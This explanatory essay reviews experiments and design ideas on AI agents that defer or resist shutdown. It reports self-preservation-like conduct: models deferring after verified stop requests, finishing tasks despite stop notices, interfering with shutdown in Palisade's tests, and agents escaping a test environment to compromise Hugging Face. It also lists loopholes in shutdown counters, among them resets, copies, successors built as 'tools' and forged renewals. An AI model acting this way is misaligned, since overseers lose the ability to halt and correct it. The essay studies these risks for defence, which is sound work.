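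Some recorded deferrals may not be deferrals. In the replies in the fourth row, the model agrees to stop but uses the command for postponing, so it may have picked the wrong command. These replies account for nearly half of the non-compliance with the plain instruction to stop on SWE-chat, almost all of which came from Qwen.

A model may also carry on for one reason and state another, and the researchers say their labels don't establish motives. On SWE-bench Verified, half of the non-compliant replies give no reason.

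### Deferring after confirming the request

Doubt about whether a shutdown is authorized can't easily explain why a model refuses to stop after the signature check has succeeded. In one test, Kimi confirmed that the scheduled shutdown was genuine, then answered DEFER because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of non-compliant replies came after a successful check that the request was genuine. About four in five of those were DEFER, meaning the reply requested a delay. Among non-compliant replies without a successful check, only about one in eight was DEFER, and most of the rest continued the task.

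This doesn't mean that checking leads to deferral. The models chose whether to check, and those that checked usually stopped. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen failed to comply in 1.8 per cent of replies that followed a successful check and 28.7 per cent of those that didn't.

We can't tell whether Kimi would have stopped after submitting its fix, because the test ended with its reply.

### Finishing first and then stopping

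In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) let agents run to the end of a task after a request to stop. Each agent had to check a server's health by running a few harmless commands and then write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a notice to issue no more commands and report back.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, didn't stop in any of 40 runs. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, essentially the rest of the job. When the notice appeared in the output of a command, they never mentioned it. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but still finished the job. Munirathinam describes the pattern as "finish and then mention it", sometimes with an apology.

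The agents that received no notice also stopped after finishing the health check, so the request made no difference to when the agents stopped. They stopped because they ran out of work, although this looks like late compliance. An agent with an endless supply of work might not stop at all.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in the same experiment, stopping in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. In a simulated task with six models, Gemini stopped in all 20 runs, but none of the other five stopped in more than 5 of 20. A program outside the model that ended the run as soon as the notice arrived worked all 120 times, which its design guaranteed. These are small samples from a single author, and most of the models are no longer recent, so the results are better evidence that this behaviour exists than of how common it is now.

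### Palisade's experiments

The best-known experiments on shutdown resistance come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues there gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine. They counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and then answered more problems.

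According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, but in only 2 per cent when told that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

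*The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that most models in Palisade's experiments resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the "system prompt". Developers can put standing instructions there, and models are supposed to give them more weight than an ordinary message from a user. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) says that Palisade also tested a robot in December 2025.

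This is resistance, not deferral, and Palisade's measure doesn't count a model that delays a little and then lets the shutdown happen.

### The dispute over conflicting instructions

Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argued in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* that the models were trying to follow conflicting instructions. The models had to finish the problems and also allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, without being told clearly which came first.

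They built a similar test and ran it 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro for each version of the instructions. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything except going straight to the shutdown as a failure.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Went straight to shutdown |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
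| Complying with shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |

With the last two sets of instructions, o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in about 500 runs each. All three models always complied when the shutdown request came after they submitted their answers.

In many of the 93 per cent of runs not included in the first row's 7 per cent, the model tried to submit its answers early or save its work. This measure would count a run as a failure even if the model did this and then stopped, so the 93 per cent combines finishing work first with resisting shutdown.

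A small replication supports both groups' results. In BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, o4-mini resisted in about 15 per cent of 100 runs of Palisade's test, compared with 23 per cent in Palisade's much larger sample. It never resisted when given instructions like Google DeepMind's. But a model that resists 3 per cent of the time would still show no resistance in about one in twenty sets of 100 runs.

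The two groups disagree mainly about how much the result should worry us. Their explanations are closer than they may seem, since Palisade blames incomplete tasks in the title of its paper, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't rule out a mild preference for staying on. A commenter on their post argued that treating shutdown as an obstacle to the current task is exactly the reasoning safety researchers have long feared, even if clear instructions can outweigh it for now. A reply defended the distinction between a goal a user sets in a conversation and a lasting drive to survive, because users can also tell a model which of their instructions comes first.

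Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single, harmless task and that most of the remaining problem came from one model. These are good reasons not to predict disasters from the result, but they are less relevant to whether models put off stopping in everyday work, where tasks are usually harmless too.

### Other explanations for carrying on

Conflicting instructions could also explain some of the deferrals in *ShutdownMod*. The requests were to stop at once, but the standing instructions listed DEFER as a possible answer. A model might reasonably have concluded that a short delay was allowed.

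Pressure to finish is another possible explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of the recordings to 1.2 per cent near the end, and models said more often in late replies that the work was almost done. The warning about the token budget produced the most non-compliance there. Kimi responded to one such warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". But on Terminal-Bench 2 the rate was lowest near the end, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed.

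Some models may just be bad at handling interruptions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on long web tasks in which users added to, revised or withdrew their requests partway through. Even capable agents often continued on outdated assumptions. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) similarly found that models that do well when uninterrupted can do badly when new information or a time limit interrupts them. An agent like this could carry on after a shutdown request even if it had no preference for staying on.

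Models may also treat the shutdown as part of a test. In 89 per cent of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning in the Google DeepMind experiment, its written reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. In *ShutdownMod*, two other AI models rated from 0 to 1 how likely each conversation was to be a test. The average was about 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2, but only 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for genuine conversations. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the better guide to behaviour in real use.

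The evidence for a drive to survive is weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and finds that both offer weak support for such a drive. It concludes that the studies' dramatic scenarios could have triggered simpler patterns of behaviour that look like self-preservation.

### What a test of endless postponement would need

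In these experiments, models clearly refused to shut down in some cases and finished their task first in others. No model deferred request after request without end, but none of the experiments repeated the request after each deferral until the model stopped.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It describes models deliberately trained to value their own continued operation. Another model talked to them for up to eight turns in each of 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, and a judge scored how strongly they tried to preserve themselves. One conversation scored 8 out of 10 because the model argued clearly for staying on, although it neither refused nor deceived anyone. The scores don't measure how long the models would keep running.

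We can't tell from single requests whether a model would keep deferring. Kimi deferred 10 per cent of unsigned requests on Terminal-Bench 2. If it had the same independent chance of deferring each new request, it would defer three times in a row only once in 1,000 cases, and it would soon stop. But if whatever caused the first deferral always caused another, 10 per cent of its runs would never stop.

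A better test would repeat the request after every deferral and give the agent new work whenever it finished a task. Otherwise the agent might stop only because it had nothing left to do, as GPT-4o did.

A test for the procrastination paradox would also need an open-ended request, but all six requests in *ShutdownMod* tell the agent to stop immediately. The experiments don't give the models a theory in which to prove that their successors will stop. None of the labels for stated reasons covers trust in a later version. The closest is "nearly finished", which covers replies that ask for a moment to wrap up.

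A model might defer shutdown a thousand times without having any view about its successors, because it always had something left to finish. Researchers could ask it at each deferral when it expected to stop. If it repeatedly answered that it would stop after the current task and then started another, its mistake would be closer to present bias than to the procrastination paradox.

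## How can a shutdown requirement be written so that it cannot be passed on without end?

The requirement has to name a step by which the agent must be off, and the agent must be unable to change that step. Computer scientists have had terms for the difference between requirements with and without a deadline since the 1970s. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) separates safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Its example of a liveness property is that a program will terminate if its input is correct.

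"The agent eventually stops" is a liveness property, and "the agent is never running after step 100" is a safety property. "Safety" is a technical term here and has no special connection with danger.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction precise in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states. If the program finishes, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of such runs.

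- It is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can repair the breach.
- It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it.

An agent still running at step 101 has broken the requirement to be off after step 100, and nothing it does later can change that. Under the open-ended requirement, an agent that has kept running for a million steps can still comply by stopping at the next step and staying off. The same is true after any finite number of steps, so no finite record can reveal a breach.

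A promise to stop "within some number of steps" doesn't help if nobody states the number, because it means the same as "eventually". A requirement on average response time has a similar weakness, because an agent that responded slowly to its first ten shutdown requests could still improve its average later. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) splits a requirement on response times into a safety part, which checks that the longest response stays within a permitted bound, and a liveness part, which tracks the average.

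The date also makes trust between versions safe, because the chain of sound theories in Fallenstein's note supports goals about what never happens. It also lets auditors check the requirement over a limited number of steps, a kind of check that *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* shows is feasible.

If the requirement is only that the agent be off at some step up to 100, the agent can meet it by switching itself off at step 50, then start again at step 51 and keep running indefinitely. Requiring that the agent never run after step 100 prevents this.

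### A count that runs down

One way to build the date into a chain of successors is to give them a count. Suppose a shutdown request sets the count k to 3, and every version of the agent follows two rules.

1. A version whose count is above 0 may continue only if it hands its successor a smaller whole number, which can't be less than 0.
2. A version whose count is 0 must stop.

The version that receives the request has a count of 3. If it continues, it can pass on a count of at most 2, the next version can pass on at most 1, and the one after that can pass on only 0. The version with 0 stops. Any earlier version may also stop.

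A version with count c has at most c versions after it. If c is 0, the version stops, so none come after it. If c is larger, the successor has a count of at most c − 1, so at most c − 1 versions come after the successor, which makes at most c including the successor itself. This induction has a base case, which the agents in the button story lacked. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of liveness properties depend on a well-foundedness argument. The count supplies one because whole numbers can't keep getting smaller forever.

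The first version can still leave the shutdown to a later version because it predicts that the later version will stop, but now that prediction is true.

The first version also doesn't need to trust any other version's theory, because the last version stops when its count is 0, regardless of what it can prove. The first version can confirm this by reading the code, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. Unlike agents in a descending hierarchy of theories, these agents don't get weaker at reasoning. An agent that nobody has asked to stop can modify itself any number of times.

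The rules have to specify whole numbers. If fractions were allowed, the versions could pass on 1.5, then 0.75, then 0.375, and never reach 0. The rules also have to specify the starting number. Weaver's constants fall by one at each step but never run out, because he leaves the first one unspecified.

Operators who don't know how long a clean shutdown takes might let the agent choose the starting number and then hold it to its choice. Any number would make it stop eventually, but it could choose one as large as a billion. If it could also put off choosing, the paradox would return, since each version could prove that a later one would choose. To prevent both problems, the operators would need to set a maximum and require the agent to choose at the first step.

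### Where the count breaks

The simplest way this can fail is if a repeated request resets the count. Suppose the software sets the count to 3 whenever a shutdown request arrives, and operators send another request whenever the count falls to 1. The count goes 3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, and the agent never stops. A repeated request should be able to lower the count but never raise it.

Copies cause the same trouble, because a backup from before the request has no count. *The Law of Stop* points out that an agent's program can start again elsewhere after an operator shuts down its server. A calendar date is harder to lose than a count if every copy has to look it up in a shared record before running. Every copy must then stop on the same date, no matter how many copies came before it.

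A version might also build several successors. If each version with a count above 0 builds two, the original count of 3 allows 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 versions. If each builds a thousand, the same count allows more than a billion. Each line of descent still has at most three handovers, but if the versions take turns to run, the last one could start years after the request.

Designers can limit the total number of successors by giving each version a count of how many versions may follow it. When a version builds a successor, its own count drops by 1 plus the count it gives the successor, and it may not drop below 0. A version with a count of 3 could build one successor with a count of 2, or one with 1 and another with 0, or three with 0. In each case, at most three versions can follow it. The rule also has to cover every program that carries on the agent's work, or the agent could call its next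 successor a tool and build it without a count.

The count may never start if the agent decides whether a shutdown request is genuine, because each version of the agent could leave the checking to the next. Models in the *ShutdownMod* experiments often called genuine requests suspicious.

Having the agent believe every request would not solve the problem, because an impostor could send one. *The Law of Stop* cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. The article proposes that a mechanism independent of the agent should authenticate the command and check the sender's authority. The agent should not get to decide whether a valid command binds it.

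Another approach is to require the agent to stop unless it is told to continue. Railway crews used to clip small explosive charges to the rails behind a stalled train to warn the next driver. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required a driver who set one off to stop, then proceed cautiously, and to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. *The Law of Stop* describes a similar proposal for computer chips that keep working only if somebody regularly renews their authorization. An agent on such a chip always has a limited time left before shutdown, so it gains nothing by denying that a shutdown request arrived.

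An agent may benefit from forging a renewal or persuading someone to grant one. The article itself warns that the scheme depends on who decides on renewals and what evidence they have.

### Which remedies carry over to shutdown?

The remedies for the paradox were designed to get agents to press a button while still trusting their successors. The table shows what happens when the task is instead an open-ended request to shut down, assuming the agent stops by default when it can't justify continuing.

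| Remedy | Does it end the deferral? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One standard theory, with no trust in successors' proofs | Yes, at once | The agent also rejects harmless changes to itself |
| Theories that get weaker at each step | Yes, when the agent runs out of weaker theories | Ordinary changes use up the same supply |
| The chain of consistency proofs | Yes, at once | The agent can use time to wind down only if the request has a date |
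| Weaver's graded assertibility | No, every version may defer | |
| Discounting | Only if a step of delay loses more than a step of work earns | The agent cares little about distant deadlines |

Discounting worked for the button because the agent earned nothing until somebody pressed it. A running agent usually earns something from its work.

Suppose that stopping is worth 10 whenever it happens, each step of work is worth 2, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Stopping now is worth 10. Working for one more step and then stopping is worth

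2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11

Working forever is worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20, while stopping now is worth 10, so the agent never stops, even though it has no false belief about its successors. Delaying by one step reduces the value of stopping from 10 to 9, but the agent gains 2 by working during that step.

A direct penalty for delay works better. If the agent loses 3 for each step it runs after the request, one more step is worth 2 − 3 + 9 = 8, and the agent stops at once. The penalty has to be larger than what the agent gains by waiting, so designers need some idea of how much the agent values its work.

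Discounting can also undermine a deadline. Suppose the agent will lose 1,000 if it is still running after step 100. With the same discount factor, the agent at step 0 values that loss at less than 0.03. For an immediate gain of 1, it would start machinery that nobody could stop by step 100. If the deadline were step 10, the agent would value the same loss at about 349 and would not start the machinery. A short deadline therefore works better for an agent that discounts heavily, though it may leave too little time to stop safely.

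### How much time should the agent have?

As *The Law of Stop* observes, a law can't make a moving train stop faster than physics allows. Regulators can instead limit its speed and set minimum standards for its brakes and its distance from other trains, so that it can stop in the space available.

A shutdown deadline limits an agent in the same way. If the agent must be off within 10 minutes of a request, it shouldn't start any job that would take 15 minutes to stop safely. It might have to refuse to move a hospital's records to a new database, for example, if an interruption in the first hour would corrupt them. So the deadline prevents some useful work even if nobody ever asks the agent to stop.

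Requiring an immediate shutdown can be worse than allowing a delay. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt may cause the explosion or leak it was meant to prevent. *The Law of Stop* describes two kinds of stop in machinery standards: category 0, which cuts the power immediately, and category 1, which slows the machine in a controlled way before cutting the power. A shutdown request with a grace period resembles category 1, with the power cut on a set date whether or not the agent has finished.

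Letting the agent judge how long it needs makes the shutdown requirement open-ended again, even though the agent knows most about its own work. Every version of the agent can judge that it needs one more step.

*The Law of Stop* explains that on current passenger carriages, pulling the alarm between stations doesn't apply the brakes. The driver decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. The rule is reasonable because the platform's location is fixed. But an agent told to stop at "the next safe point" could decide for itself what counts as one, and could always choose a point after its current job.

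The article finds the same weakness in law. The EU AI Act requires a firm that uses a high-risk AI system to suspend it when the firm has reason to think the system may present a risk. So the firm that wants to keep using the system decides whether the duty to stop applies.

A fixed grace period prevents an agent from postponing shutdown forever, but it will sometimes be too short or too long. If the agent gets 10 minutes and needs 12, it loses power in the middle of a handover, and if it needs only 2, it may spend the other 8 on its own work. Operators could allow extensions if someone other than the agent grants them. With a 10-minute period and at most two 5-minute extensions, the agent is still off within 20 minutes. Without a limit on extensions, people could keep granting them forever, each for a sensible reason, though there would at least be a record of who allowed each one.

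The grace period also needs to be revised when the system changes. In 1898, the guard of a stalled Metropolitan train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile to lay the warning charges, unless he reached a signal box first, and the 1933 rule book kept the same distance. According to *The Law of Stop*, the method became impractical as trains got faster, because guards had to walk further to give the next train room to stop. Crews now rely mainly on radio, telephones and track circuits. A grace period that suits this year's agent may be too short for a successor that runs more services at once.

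An agent can meet its shutdown deadline and still leave things in a dangerous state, so a shutdown requirement should also list what the agent must do to stop safely. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. When a locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down as the railway's instructions directed, which cut off the air supply to the brakes. The train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canada's regulators responded with rules about securing a train after it has stopped. For a software agent, the equivalent duties are to cancel scheduled tasks and hand over services.

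### Who should keep the clock?

An agent that keeps its own clock can plan an orderly finish. But the clock is then a number in the agent's memory, which the agent can misread, overwrite or fail to pass on. Asking the agent to check the clock only adds another judgement that it can get wrong.

*The Law of Stop* argues that the law should place duties outside the agent if nobody can guarantee a stop from inside it. A language model only produces text, and a separate program turns that text into actions. Ordinary software can therefore halt the agent, whatever the model writes, by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection. Software of this general kind ended all 120 runs in Munirathinam's simulated task.

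The difficulty is reaching everything the agent has set in motion. The article lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the surrounding program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Intervening at only one of them isn't enough. Stopping the model doesn't cancel instructions it has already issued. If an operator cuts off one tool, the program may try another. Cutting the power doesn't reverse a payment already made, and it may destroy records that investigators need.

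Different firms often control these places, so an outside clock may work only if several of them act together. *The Law of Stop* proposes that each firm have a legal duty to keep its means of stopping the agent working and to use it when ordered. The firms would agree on a plan before the agent went into service.

Existing law is far from this. The article surveys 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and finds binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems "to a halt in a safe state", but it doesn't define a safe state, and the provision contains no deadline. California's AI Transparency Act gives a provider 96 hours to revoke a customer's licence if the customer alters the system so that it can no longer label its output as required, but the system can go on running for everybody else.

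An outside clock is useful only if the agent can't reach it. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. In July 2026, as *The Law of Stop* recounts, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, got onto the internet and compromised the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's own defences stopped them before anyone there knew where the attack came from.

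The two kinds of clock work best together. With a 10-minute grace period, the agent could use its own clock to finish winding down by minute 8, and the outside mechanism could cut its access at minute 10. If the agent's clock ran slow, or a successor reset it, the agent would be cut off before it finished winding down, but it would still stop on time.

The agent's theory also has to include the outside deadline, or each version may leave the handover to a later one until the cut-off comes.
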